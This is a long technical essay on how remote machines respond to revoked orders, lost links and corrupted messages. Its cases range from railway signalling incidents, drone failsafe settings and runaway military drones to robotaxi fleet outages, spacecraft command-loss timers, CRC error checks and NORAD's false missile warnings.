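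Before any of these messages is sent, someone may have to work out which trains need it. Europe's Rail's *Emergency shortening of MA for a specific location by Signaller action* (2026) describes warnings that reach the signaller from track workers, drivers, weather services or rockfall detectors not directly connected to the signalling. The signaller then has to match the location to the trains. A companion draft, Europe's Rail's *Reducing Movement Permission by signaller action for an area* (2026), covers emergency stops for selected trains around a danger area, but leaves automatic train selection to a separate scenario.

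Emergency messages also need a working radio link. As a safeguard against a broken link, there is a limit on how long a train may go without a safe message from the radio block centre before it reacts. ERA, the EU's rail agency, defines this limit in *T_NVCONTACT*. Under SUBSET-026, each railway chooses the limit and one of three reactions: an emergency stop, normal braking, or nothing. The limit can be up to 254 seconds, or infinite. At 160 km/h, a train with a 40-second limit covers almost 1.8 km before it reacts.

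If the railway sets no values for the contact timer, the specification defaults to an infinite limit and no reaction. A train with these defaults and a 10 km authority can lose contact and run all 10 km, even if the signaller sends an emergency stop in the first minute. The train must still stop where its authority ends, but a working contact timer would stop it far sooner. A railway with patchy radio coverage may accept the longer run because a strict timer would halt trains in every gap.

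### The speed limits that disappeared

A movement authority fails safely because a train without one has to stop, but a train that doesn't receive a speed restriction goes faster. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes a case of lost speed restrictions in Wales in October 2017.

The line had seven temporary speed restrictions, all to give people at level crossings enough time to see an approaching train. The radio block centre included them in the authorities it sent, and there were no signs beside the track. Shortly after 23:00 on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted itself because a train had requested a stretch of track that now belonged to another train's authority. It was designed to do this for safety, and did so 10 to 12 times a year. During the restart, the three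 trains in the area received no authorities, and the lease worked as intended.

The restart erased the restrictions because the radio block centre kept them in volatile memory and relied on a separate server to load them again. That server had a fault and loaded nothing, probably because of a corrupted database. RAIB could not confirm the cause because staff had deleted the database while restoring the service, and the system had overwritten its logs.

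The designers had expected signallers to catch such a failure. After each restart, the signallers compared the restrictions on a screen with a printed list before pressing a button to resume traffic. That night the screen still held data from before the restart. It showed every restriction with a green flag, so it matched the printed list, and the server wrongly enabled the button. The check depended on the faulty part of the server, which both loaded the restrictions and supplied the data on the screen.

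There were clues that nobody was in a position to use. An error message appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where no staff normally worked. The green flags came back all at once instead of one by one, but nobody had asked the signallers to watch for that. The next morning, three trains passed over the line without their drivers reporting a problem. The fourth ran at about 80 km/h through a 30 km/h restriction at a level crossing near Barmouth, and its driver then reported a fault with his display. Nobody was hurt.

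The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had already avoided this problem on a French high-speed line with similar equipment by storing the restrictions in memory that survives a restart. It told RAIB that it had not considered this change necessary on the Cambrian line because the signallers checked the screen. Stewart (2024), writing for the British rail regulator, recorded the last two of RAIB's five recommendations as closed.

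Permanent memory would have prevented this incident, but a more general remedy is to make a missing list look different from an empty one. The server could send the number of restrictions and a version number with every list, and the radio block centre could refuse to issue authorities until it has a complete one. Alternatively, the designers could make 30 km/h the normal limit at these crossings and require trains to receive permission for any higher speed. Lost data would then slow the trains down, though this would cause more delays.

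### Certificates that expire within days

Web browsers show how this works on a much larger scale. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. If a thief copies the key, the company that issued the certificate can revoke the certificate. But it still looks valid until its expiry date, so each browser has to find out about the revocation.

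For years, browsers could use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check with the issuer whether a certificate had been revoked. Most browsers failed open, meaning they accepted the certificate if no answer came. One reason was that hotel networks often block everything except the login page until a guest logs in, and the blocked traffic can include the status check for that page's certificate. Also, if browsers had required an answer, an outage at one issuer would have made all of its customers' sites unreachable.

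The check therefore failed when it was needed. A thief must intercept a visitor's traffic to impersonate the site, and someone who can do that can usually block the status check too. In 2012, Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, compared such checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Even a successful check could miss a recent revocation, because industry rules let an issuer's signed answer stay valid for up to ten days.

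Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, shut down its OCSP service in August 2025. Its main reason was privacy, because the issuer could learn from each request which site a person at a given internet address was visiting. The service was also expensive to run, with about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. Let's Encrypt still publishes lists of revoked certificates, which browser makers can collect and send to their users in advance. Firefox does this with a compressed list, so an attacker gains nothing by blocking one connection during an attack. A browser that has been offline for a while may have an old list.

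Short-lived certificates make revocation lists less important. In January 2026 Let's Encrypt gave everyone access to certificates that last 160 hours, a little under a week. A thief who copies the key can use such a certificate for at most 160 hours, even if no browser ever receives notice of the theft. But the website has to renew in time. If it first tries to renew halfway through the certificate's life, it has about 80 hours to fix a failed renewal before visitors see a warning, which is the equivalent of a false stop.

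As of October 2026, website owners still had to choose these certificates. Let's Encrypt's standard certificate lasts 90 days, which it plans to cut to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 days in February 2028. The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate issuers and browser makers, has limited new certificates to 200 days since March 2026, down from 398. The limit is due to fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Even then, a thief could use a stolen certificate for more than six weeks if it wasn't on the browsers' lists.

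## What should a machine do when it hears nothing?

When a drone's lease expires in flight, what it does next depends on what its designer chose beforehand. The drone no longer receives valid messages, a state engineers call a lost link, and its software can't identify the cause. If the operator sent a revocation that never arrived, the drone's programmed response to silence also determines whether it still carries out the withdrawn order.

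### Stop, hold, return, land or carry on

Suppose a drone is carrying a parcel to a house 3 km away. The operator sees children in the garden and revokes the delivery, but the link drops before the command reaches the drone.

If the drone continues its mission, it lowers the parcel among the children. Continuing is the worst reaction to a lost revocation, but designers have good reasons to choose it. A drone that inspects power lines behind a hill may lose contact on every pass and would never finish if it turned back each time. The drone maker DeltaQuad sells a tactical model for missions in which the company expects stealth flying to interrupt communication. US policy restricts what certain weapons may do after losing contact.

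Holding position keeps the parcel away from the garden and gives the link time to recover, but it drains the battery. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, a page of the manual for a related model, warns about pausing the aircraft while its link-loss reaction is turned off. If the link then fails, the pilot can't issue new commands, and the aircraft stays where it is until the link recovers or a low battery triggers another reaction.

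Returning to the launch point usually brings a drone back into radio range, and many local regulations require it, according to DeltaQuad. But the drone needs its current position, enough charge for the trip, and a launch point that is still usable. A drone launched from a moving ship may return to open water. The charge needed also depends on the wind. At an airspeed of 15 m/s, a 3 km trip home takes 200 seconds in still air but ten minutes against a 10 m/s headwind. If the drone first waits five minutes for the link to recover, it needs 15 minutes of reserve charge in that headwind.

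Landing on the spot avoids the trip. The chip maker NXP recommends it for its own drones when they lose the remote-control signal, though it tells users to evaluate what is best in their situation. But the drone may come down on a motorway, in a lake or in the same garden.

An immediate stop is often the best choice for a slow vehicle on the ground. A drone with its motors off falls.

### The order of reactions in PX4

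Most designers combine several of these reactions. For example, *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the current manual for the open-source drone autopilot PX4, describes the loss of the pilot's remote control and the loss of the data link to a ground station as separate events, each with its own timeout and reaction.

The remote-control timeout has to be short, because until it runs out the drone keeps flying as if the pilot's sticks were still in their last known position. A drone flying a stored mission can tolerate a longer timeout, since it has a route to follow. After the timeout, PX4 by default holds position for a set time before doing anything more drastic. This pause gives the pilot time to notice the problem and, if any link still works, to take over by switching to another flight mode, since moving the sticks isn't enough.

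If the delivery drone has a ten-second data-link timeout and a five-second hold, it flies on at 15 m/s for ten seconds after the last message, covering 150 m, then hovers for five seconds and turns back. If it was less than 150 m from the garden when the link dropped, it reaches the garden before the timeout expires.

PX4 ranks the possible reactions by severity:

1. do nothing
2. send a warning
3. hold position (a fixed-wing aircraft circles)
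4. return
5. land
6. stop the motors
7. terminate the flight, which turns off all controllers and can release a parachute

If two problems occur together, PX4 takes the more severe reaction. For example, if the user has chosen "return" for a lost remote control and "land" for a lost ground station, a drone that loses both will land. The rule is easy to predict, but the ranking doesn't depend on what is below the drone, so landing outranks returning even over a lake.

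A machine may also be unable to carry out its programmed reaction. A jammer that blocks the control link may also block satellite navigation, and a drone can't fly home without knowing its position. If the PX4 autopilot loses its position estimate during an autonomous flight, it tries to return, then to land, and finally just to descend, depending on how much position information is left.

PX4 can compare the battery's remaining flight time with the time needed to get home, and turn back while it still has enough charge. If the user never entered the battery's capacity, this protection may not work at all, and PX4 gives no warning that it is missing. Users can also turn off the link-loss reactions completely, or have PX4 ignore a lost link in certain flight modes. Two drones running the same software can therefore respond to a lost link in opposite ways.

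ArduPilot, another open autopilot, also responds to a lost link in phases, according to *Plane Failsafe Function* in its manual. The first phase is a "short failsafe", which begins after a time the user sets.

The designer also has to decide what happens when the link comes back. NXP warns that its drones cancel their response to a lost remote-control connection once it returns, so the motors may start again while someone is holding the drone. It advises disarming the drone before picking it up. Similarly, if a drone resumes its old mission as soon as it receives any valid message, a brief recovery of the link can restart a delivery that the operator has been trying to revoke. Holding until a new order arrives would be safer, but someone would then have to restart every drone that flew through a short gap in coverage.

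### Three military aircraft that didn't turn back

On 2 August 2010, operators at a US Navy air station in Maryland lost contact with a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing up to 1.4 tonnes, about 75 minutes into a test flight. A Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* said a program should have made it return to the airfield immediately and land. Instead it flew 23 miles (37 km) north-northwest into restricted airspace near Washington. The operators regained control after about 30 minutes, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Fighters nearly sent to intercept runaway drone that veered off course*.

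The helicopter's onboard program was supposed to bring it back, but failed to. The Navy told FlightGlobal that it had found a "software anomaly", and The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that an unfortunate user action contributed. The flight towards Washington ended when the operators restored contact from a second ground control station. The helicopter obeyed their commands, so its receiver must have been working by then.

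On 31 January 2017, a US Army Shadow, a 450-pound surveillance drone, lost its connection shortly after a catapult launched it from Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona. A hiker found it in a tree near Denver nine days later. Stars and Stripes' *Questions hover over Army drone's 630-mile odyssey across western US* uses radar data to reconstruct its flight of about 632 miles (just over 1,000 km).

A Shadow can fly back to its launch point after losing the link, but this one didn't. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on unmanned systems, suggested that its emergency programming had failed and that it had kept its last heading. A programming failure is plausible, but the radar track doesn't fit a constant heading very well, because the aircraft flew east and then turned sharply north after crossing into New Mexico. The Army had given no official cause when the article appeared.

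The Army searched for the Shadow in Arizona, found nothing, and wrongly concluded that it had probably disintegrated nearby. The aircraft could fly for nine hours, and it averaged about 77 mph over the first 400 miles. The radio link reached 77 miles, so the aircraft could leave its range in about an hour. After that, the ground station couldn't have called it back even if its onboard radio had recovered.

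The digital rights group EFF published a procedure for Shadow flights that names a "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point", where the aircraft waits until communications return. As the name suggests, someone chooses the point beforehand with a crash in mind, but this helps only if the aircraft goes there.

On 13 September 2009, operators lost control of the third aircraft, an armed Reaper, during a combat mission over Afghanistan. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2010), repeated attempts to regain control failed, and the Air Force sent an F-15E fighter to shoot the Reaper down with a missile before it could enter Tajikistan. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* states that the aircraft had "remained on a course that would depart Afghanistan airspace" and hit a mountainside, with no reports of civilian injuries.

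That course suggests that the Reaper either never started its lost-link route or flew a wrong one. It isn't clear from the public accounts which happened. Harwood reported at the time, in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*, that an Air Force spokesman declined to speculate on the cause.

A lost-link program can also fail because the same fault destroys both the link and the systems needed to respond to its loss. On 22 June 2015, a fuel leak caused a fire on a Predator, an older relative of the Reaper. A US Air Force Abbreviated Accident Investigation Board found that the fire damaged the electrical system, the data link and the flight controls, and eventually stopped the engine. The aircraft couldn't fly its lost-link route and crashed. Designers who estimate how often a lost-link program will work should therefore not assume that the rest of the machine is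 working when the link fails.

One remedy is a limit that doesn't depend on the link. PX4 can enforce a geofence, a virtual boundary that triggers a reaction when the aircraft crosses it. The ordinary geofence reacts only after the aircraft is outside, so the development version of PX4 adds an inner boundary. For a multicopter, the manual recommends a gap of at least v²/2a between the two boundaries, the same braking distance that applies to the delivery vehicle. At a speed v of 15 m/s and a deceleration a of 3 m/s², the gap is 37.5 m, plus an allowance for wind and position errors. A geofence might have stopped any of the three runaway aircraft, unless it ran on the same software that had failed to turn them around.

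### Waiting for an answer in San Francisco

Unlike a drone, a robotaxi can stop when it hears nothing, which seems to make its choice easier. But a stopped car is an obstacle, and a company may run hundreds of robotaxis in one city.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that requests piled up, and cars stood in the road waiting for answers while traffic built up around them.

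This could happen without the link failing, because an answer stuck behind hundreds of other requests has much the same effect on a car at a junction as an answer that never arrives.

Such a system can quickly become overloaded. Suppose a company runs 800 cars and has 40 employees who can each answer two requests a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help about every 20 minutes, so the staff receive 40 requests a minute and could answer 80. In a blackout, each car needs help after five minutes of driving. The staff now answer 80 requests a minute without a break, which keeps only 400 cars moving. At any moment, the other 400 are stopped in the road, and each waits about five minutes for an answer.

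Doubling the number of employees would reduce the number of waiting cars to fewer than 100, but on a normal day the employees would be idle three quarters of the time. It is cheaper to have the cars request human checks less often. Waymo chose this option and announced a software update that gives its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. As a result, a car crosses some junctions without the human check that its designers had previously wanted.

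### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on main roads and elevated highways in Wuhan. Zhang (2026) reported in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* that police received the first calls at around 8:57 p.m. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cited a traffic officer who put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more.

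The police reported no injuries, but videos showed that other vehicles had run into some of the stopped cars, according to Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into the traffic. One passenger told reporters that he had sat on an elevated road for almost two hours between passing lorries, while his calls for help kept disconnecting, according to *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, a report from the Hong Kong news site HK01. The car then drove itself to the hard shoulder. It might have been able to do that at the start, though it isn't clear what had changed in the meantime.

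The only official cause so far is the preliminary finding of the police on the following day, a "system failure". Two more specific explanations have circulated, and they contradict each other:

- NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, a Taiwanese report that relies on Nikkei Asia and Reuters, describes a preliminary finding that Baidu engineers had ordered the moving cars to stop in order to collect data, without authorisation.
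- iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, blames a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a programmed stop on the spot.

NOWnews expected a final report by the end of May. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reports that in late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) notes that by early September, the service had restarted in some outer districts, but Baidu had still not disclosed the trigger.

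The remedy depends on the cause. If the cars lost contact with the cloud, they need a better response to silence, such as using their own sensors to drive to the roadside before stopping. If engineers sent the order, the link worked and the cars carried it out, so Baidu would need limits on who can stop a whole fleet and how many cars one order can reach.

### One car or a whole fleet

In both cities, the reaction made sense for a single car. A car that can't determine whether to cross a dark junction should wait, and a car with a serious fault should stop. Other drivers can steer around one stationary car until someone collects it. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suspect that the designers of the "safe stop" may not have adequately considered how a large-scale failure would affect traffic.

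Safety calculations for one vehicle often treat faults as independent. Suppose each of 500 robotaxis spends one hour in 1,000 stopped by a fault. If the faults are independent, an average of 0.5 cars will be stopped at any moment, and a hundred would practically never be stopped at once. But the cars share software, servers, mobile networks and remote staff. A single fault in any of these can stop all 500, and breakdown crews, helplines and traffic police then have to deal with them all at once.

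The obvious answer is to make cars less dependent on the network, and China has moved in this direction. According to iFeng, the final draft of a mandatory national standard requires a car to make a reasonable manoeuvre using its own systems, rather than leave the problem to remote staff, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The government has since released the standard, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

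But more independence makes a lost revocation more dangerous. A car that can drive for an hour without contact can spend that hour carrying out an order its operator has withdrawn. A reasonable compromise is to let the car keep only the permissions it needs to get out of the way. After losing the link, it could finish crossing a junction, leave an elevated road and drive slowly to the nearest parking place, but not pick up a new passenger or start a new trip.

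A limit on how many cars may stop at once has a similar drawback. It would prevent a careless order from blocking a city, but it would also slow the company down when it discovers a brake defect and has to get every car off the road quickly. Sending the cars to park one group at a time, starting with those on the fastest roads, would reduce the congestion but leave the last group in traffic a little longer.

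### Spacecraft that wait for weeks

A distant spacecraft can wait much longer because it has no traffic around it and nowhere to land. It also has to restore contact without help, because nobody can retrieve it. Engineers give it a command-loss timer, a countdown that restarts with every valid command from Earth. This resembles the timer behind a lease, but it typically runs for days or weeks. When it reaches zero, the spacecraft's computer treats the silence as a possible fault in its own radio equipment and tries alternatives, such as a backup receiver or a different antenna.

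NASA's Voyager 2 shows both the value of this method and its main weakness. In April 1978, less than a year after launch, controllers were busy with its twin, Voyager 1, and sent Voyager 2 no command for a week. Its timer ran out, and the computer switched from a healthy main receiver to the backup, which turned out to be defective and could not follow changes in radio frequency. After the spacecraft switched back, the main receiver failed for good. Controllers had to wait another week for the timer to select the backup again. Since then, they have had to calculate the exact frequency at which it will pick up each command.

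The timer made the first switch because it responded to an oversight on Earth as it would to a fault on board. Only the timer could make the second switch, because with no working receiver connected, the spacecraft could not receive a command from Earth to use the other receiver.

A timer of this kind doesn't suit every phase of a flight. If a spacecraft interrupts its programme during a planetary flyby to look for a signal, it can miss observations it will never have another chance to make. Engineers therefore sometimes suspend or change the spacecraft's reaction to silence during the critical hours.

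On 21 July 2023, controllers sent Voyager 2 a series of planned commands that inadvertently turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth. The spacecraft carried out the commands and lost contact. At a distance of almost 20 billion km, the centre of the beam missed Earth by about 700 million km. Voyager 2 could no longer receive ordinary commands, including one to undo the mistake, and its data no longer reached Earth.

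Voyager 2 resets its orientation several times a year on a fixed schedule to keep its antenna pointing at Earth, so its fallback didn't depend on detecting the silence. The next reset was due on 15 October. The schedule therefore acted as a lease on the bad command, limiting the wrong orientation to 86 days at most if the reset worked.

NASA didn't have to wait that long. It used its large dish near Canberra, Australia, to transmit a correction at high power toward the spacecraft, hoping that enough of the signal would reach the misaligned antenna. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and the controllers waited another 18.5 hours for a reply. On 4 August, data from Voyager 2 began to arrive again.

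## How does a garbled message become an action?

Interference can change a message on its way to a machine, which may then carry out an order that nobody gave. If a "stop" becomes a "proceed", an attempt to withdraw a permission grants one instead. Engineers have very good methods for detecting such changes, but these methods don't help if the order was already wrong when it was sent. The commands that turned Voyager 2's antenna away from Earth, for example, reached the spacecraft exactly as the controllers had sent them.

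### What a check value detects

A transmitter sends a digital message as a row of bits, each 0 or 1, for example by switching between two voltages. The receiver misreads a bit if a disturbance pushes the signal far enough towards the other value. EN 50159, the European railway standard for safety messages, lists many possible causes, including electromagnetic interference, lightning, fading radio signals, cross-talk from a neighbouring cable and ageing hardware (NEN, 2010). Maintenance staff can also cause errors by fitting the wrong part or loading the wrong software.

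Many networks detect errors with a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). The sender treats the message as a binary number, divides it by a fixed number known to both ends, and attaches the remainder as a check value. The receiver repeats the division. This kind of division has no carrying or borrowing. To subtract, the computer compares two rows of bits and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, an operation written ⊕.

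Suppose the control room orders the delivery vehicle to drive at 5 m/s, which is 0101 in binary, and the divisor is 1011. A four-bit divisor leaves a three-bit remainder, so the sender first adds three zeros to the message. It then places the divisor under the first 1 and subtracts:

0101000 ⊕ 0101100 = 0000100

The remainder is 100, so the sender transmits 0101100. The vehicle divides all seven bits by 1011, gets a remainder of zero, and accepts the order.

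If interference flips the first bit, the speed becomes 1101, or 13 m/s. The vehicle divides 1101100 by 1011, gets a remainder of 101, and discards the message. But if interference flips the first, third and fourth bits, the message becomes 1110100, which divides evenly, so the vehicle accepts an order to drive at 14 m/s.

The check misses an error whenever the pattern of flipped bits is a multiple of the divisor. Of the 127 ways to corrupt this seven-bit row, it misses 15, or about one in eight. In general, a check value of c bits misses about one in 2ᶜ randomly scrambled messages. But according to NEN, a CRC with c check bits detects every error that falls within c neighbouring bits, so even the three-bit check always catches damage to three bits in a row.

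A row of zeros also divides evenly, so it passes the CRC check. If a cable breaks and the receiver reads the lack of signal as zeros, it gets a valid order to drive at 0 m/s. This is harmless in a speed command, but not in a message where zero means "no obstacle ahead". EN 50159 requires designers to analyse this case, along with rows of ones and inverted messages. One remedy is to combine the CRC with a constant so that a row of zeros fails the check.

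### Ten bad messages a second

Suppose a fault on the vehicle's link scrambles ten messages a second, or 36,000 an hour. With a 16-bit check, the expected number that get through is

36,000 / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.55 per hour

or about one every two hours. A 32-bit check lets through 0.0000084 per hour, or one in about 120,000 hours. That is nearly 14 years for one vehicle, but if 1,000 vehicles had equally bad links, one of them would accept a scrambled message about every five days.

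Engineers compare such figures with a safety integrity level (SIL), a scale from 1 to 4 that limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. The trade magazine Control Design gives the limit for SIL 3 as 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or one in ten million hours. That limit has to cover the whole chain from the sensor to the brake, and designers typically give the network 1 or 2% of it. A 1% share allows the network 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. The 32-bit check in the example lets through about 8,400 times that many garbled messages per hour.

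Many scrambled messages that pass would contain a harmless or meaningless order, but a designer usually can't predict which ones and so has to count them all as dangerous.

Each extra check bit halves the number of damaged messages that get through, so 14 more bits would bring the vehicle within the limit. Another option is to send each message twice and compare the copies. NEN estimates that this halves the number of check bits needed, provided that no single fault can change both copies in the same way. The designer can also reduce the number of damaged messages that reach the check. With 32 check bits, the network's share allows about four damaged messages an hour to reach it.

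The estimate of one in 2ᶜ assumes that the damage is completely random. Some divisors let through a larger share of errors on a moderately noisy link than under pure noise, so designers have to test the divisor they choose. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2021), also known as IEC 61784-3, is the international standard for safety messages on factory networks. It dropped an older approximation partly because that approximation could give optimistic results. A 2024 amendment discusses a model for faults that affect several neighbouring bits at once.

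### Why a second error stops the machine

The vehicle takes a risk if it discards every damaged message and carries on, because each one is another chance for an error to go undetected. A damaged message at the safety check is also a bad sign, because networks usually have their own error checks, which remove damaged messages before they reach the safety equipment.

NEN describes three ways in which a wrong message can get past both checks. The network hardware can fail and corrupt messages, interference can cause an error that the network's own check misses, or that check can itself break down. After a breakdown of this kind, the network passes on every damaged message, and the safety check is the only remaining defence. For closed networks, whose properties the designer knows and controls, EN 50159 estimates the resulting rate of dangerous failures as

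R = k · 2⁻ᶜ / T

Here k is the share of hardware faults that disable the network's check without anyone noticing, and T is the shortest time the machine tolerates between two detected errors. Designers have to set k to 1 unless they have evidence for a lower value. A 32-bit check with a T of one hour gives 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, well within the network's share. A 16-bit check would need a T of about 15,000 hours, so a second detected error within 21 months would have to stop the machine.

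OPC UA Safety, a protocol for safety messages between industrial controllers, applies such a limit. The IEC has adopted it as an international standard, *OPC Unified Architecture* (2025). In an earlier version described by the OPC Foundation, the receiver continues after an isolated error. If another error follows within a set interval, the receiver switches to fail-safe values, and an operator has to acknowledge the fault before normal operation resumes.

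The interval is 6, 60 or 600 minutes, depending on the required SIL. The OPC Foundation's *Constraints on the calculation of system characteristics* states that the CRC fails to detect at most a fraction of 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ of errors, slightly above the ideal value for 32 bits. At one error an hour, this means at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour, less than half of the SIL 3 share.

The drawback is that a noisy network causes false stops. The OPC Foundation acknowledges that a safety function becomes practically unusable if the network produces errors more often than the interval allows. A radio link that damages one message every 40 minutes would repeatedly stop a machine with a 60-minute interval, even if the check caught every error.

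If the vehicle discards a "stop" command that fails the check, it keeps driving until another copy arrives or its lease expires, just as if the command had been lost. The check therefore has to be used with the retries and time limits that deal with lost messages.

### A network that nobody has to trust

The railway and factory standards both allow safety messages to travel over networks not designed for safety. Engineers call such a network a black channel, because the safety argument doesn't depend on what happens inside it. The equipment at each end adds and verifies its own check values, message numbers and time limits, and the network carries them like any other data. This design applies the end-to-end argument of Saltzer and colleagues to safety.

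A factory can therefore send its emergency-stop messages over the same cables as its production data. With the alternative, a white channel, engineers must also assess the network's own components.

EN 50159 sets two conditions that keep the safety check independent of the network. The check must differ from the network's own, for example by using a different CRC divisor, because identical CRCs would miss the same errors. Safety messages must also have a different structure from ordinary messages, so that corruption can't turn one into the other.

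The standard then matches each type of error, which it calls a threat, with the defences that can detect it. The examples below follow NEN's.

| Threat | Example on a railway | Possible defences |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | An old "maximum speed 250 km/h" arrives again in a slow section | Sequence number, time stamp |
| Deletion | An emergency stop disappears | Sequence number |
| Insertion | A message from another sender gets into the exchange | Sequence number, source identifier, feedback message, identification procedure |
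| Wrong order | One message takes a longer route and another overtakes it | Sequence number, time stamp |
| Corruption | 30 km/h becomes 250 km/h | Check value, cryptography |
| Delay | Heavy traffic holds up a message | Time stamp, time-out |
| Masquerade | An attacker poses as the control centre | Feedback message, identification procedure, cryptography |

A sequence number exposes a missing message only when the next one arrives. If the emergency stop is lost and the next message comes ten minutes later, the train can't detect the gap until then. Many systems therefore send messages at fixed intervals and combine the numbers with a time-out, so that the train also reacts when messages stop arriving.

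A feedback message is a reply that can repeat the contents of the original. The sender can compare the two and notice that a 30 has become a 250. NEN points out that a return channel offers no protection by itself, because a person or a system has to make the comparison and act on it.

IEC 61784-3 has a very similar list for factories but adds addressing errors, in which a message goes to the wrong device. If a stop order for a dangerous robot reaches its neighbour instead, the neighbour halts and the dangerous robot keeps moving. Designers can prevent this by identifying the connection in each message.

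A CRC, like any plain checksum, doesn't protect against deliberate alteration, so networks that outsiders might access also need cryptography. NEN's guidance puts GSM-R, the railways' own mobile radio system, in the same category as the public internet.

The black channel method is better at blocking wrong messages than at delivering correct ones. A network failure does no harm to a train that stops when it receives no messages, but a drone that loses its link has to keep flying. EN 50159 doesn't cover network reliability or overload prevention, although it describes reliability and availability as major aspects of overall safety.

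### Missiles in the blank spaces

On 3 June 1980, the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) sent several military command posts a false warning of a mass missile attack. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, traced the warning to a faulty component in a communications computer. In later testimony, GAO (1985) described the component as a malfunctioning hardware chip and also blamed lax test procedures.

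NORAD tested its communication lines by sending warning messages that usually listed zero attacking missiles, but a faulty component began writing other numbers into them. NORAD called a threat assessment conference of senior officers, and the false warnings put US nuclear forces on alert. Three days later, the same component caused another false warning during operational testing.

The numbers were already wrong when the messages left NORAD, so the lines seem to have carried the messages correctly. If the communications computer calculates a check value after a faulty component has changed the numbers, the value matches the wrong numbers. To catch this fault, the computer that counts the missiles has to calculate the value, and the command post has to verify it. The communications computer then becomes part of the black channel.

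A range check, which rejects values outside set limits, would probably not have helped the missile warning system. That system existed to report mass attacks, so its designers could hardly make it reject large numbers. A range check could stop the delivery vehicle from accepting 14 m/s if its limit is 10 m/s.

GAO concluded that there had been too few software checks on outgoing warnings. NORAD made three changes:

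- New programs traced each message through its preparation, to ensure that the outgoing version matched the input.
- A display in the NORAD command post showed what was going out to the other posts, and the commander had to release every warning.
- Line tests used a standard test message instead of a blank warning.

Tracing the messages addresses the fault most directly, since the output showed missiles that were not in the input. The commander's release adds a separate confirmation, but it takes time when minutes matter, and it works only if the display shows the real outgoing message. On the Cambrian line, signallers confirmed speed restrictions on a screen whose data came from the faulty part of the system.

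The new test message is the simplest of the three changes and perhaps the best. A fault that writes a number into a plain test message no longer produces a missile warning. EN 50159 likewise requires safety messages and ordinary ones to have different structures.

On 9 November 1979, test data for a simulated mass attack got into the live warning computers and caused a false alarm. Checking the outgoing warnings against the input would not have prevented it, because the warnings accurately reported the simulated data. NORAD responded by building a separate test centre for $16 million, so that staff no longer had to test software on the live system.

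### Two spacecraft lost to valid commands

An order can also be wrong because its senders made a mistake. The draft text of *EN 50159* (2026), the new railway standard, states that meeting its requirements does not protect against misuse by authorised sources, whether intentional or not. Two space missions ended because of senders' mistakes.

Phobos 1, a Soviet probe, was on its way to Mars in late August 1988 when controllers sent it a command sequence with a one-character error. The sequence started a routine meant for ground testing, which switched off the thrusters that kept the probe facing the Sun. The solar panels turned away from the light and the batteries ran down. The probe didn't respond at the next planned contact, on 2 September. Engineers had known that the routine was dangerous in flight, but it was stored in permanent memory, and removing it would have meant replacing the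 computer shortly before launch. By some accounts, controllers should have run the sequence through a checking computer on the ground, but that computer was out of order, so they sent the sequence unchecked.

In November 1982, controllers sent new software to Viking 1, a NASA lander that had worked on Mars for more than six years. The update was meant to improve the charging of its ageing batteries, but it overwrote data the lander needed to point its antenna at Earth, and contact ended. Attempts to restore contact over the following months failed.

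Check values, sequence numbers and cryptography on the radio link would not have stopped either message, because the spacecraft received what the controllers had sent. Both commands also removed the means of revoking them, since Phobos 1 lost power for its radio and Viking 1's antenna lost its aim. After the similar mistake with Voyager 2, controllers could still reach the spacecraft with a high-power signal, and its scheduled reset remained as a fallback.

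A range check on memory addresses could have saved Viking 1. The lander would have rejected a battery update addressed to any memory not reserved for battery software. For Phobos 1, the limits would have had to depend on the phase of the mission. Switching off the thrusters was a normal command during ground tests, so a check on the command alone would have allowed it, but the computer could have refused all ground-test routines after launch.

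Simulating the commands on a copy of the spacecraft's computer before sending them would probably have caught both errors. The copy has to match the real machine exactly, including forgotten test routines and every software change made since launch. The simulation also has to run long enough. A test of the Viking update that ended once the batteries were charging properly would have missed the damage, which appeared only when the lander next had to point its antenna.

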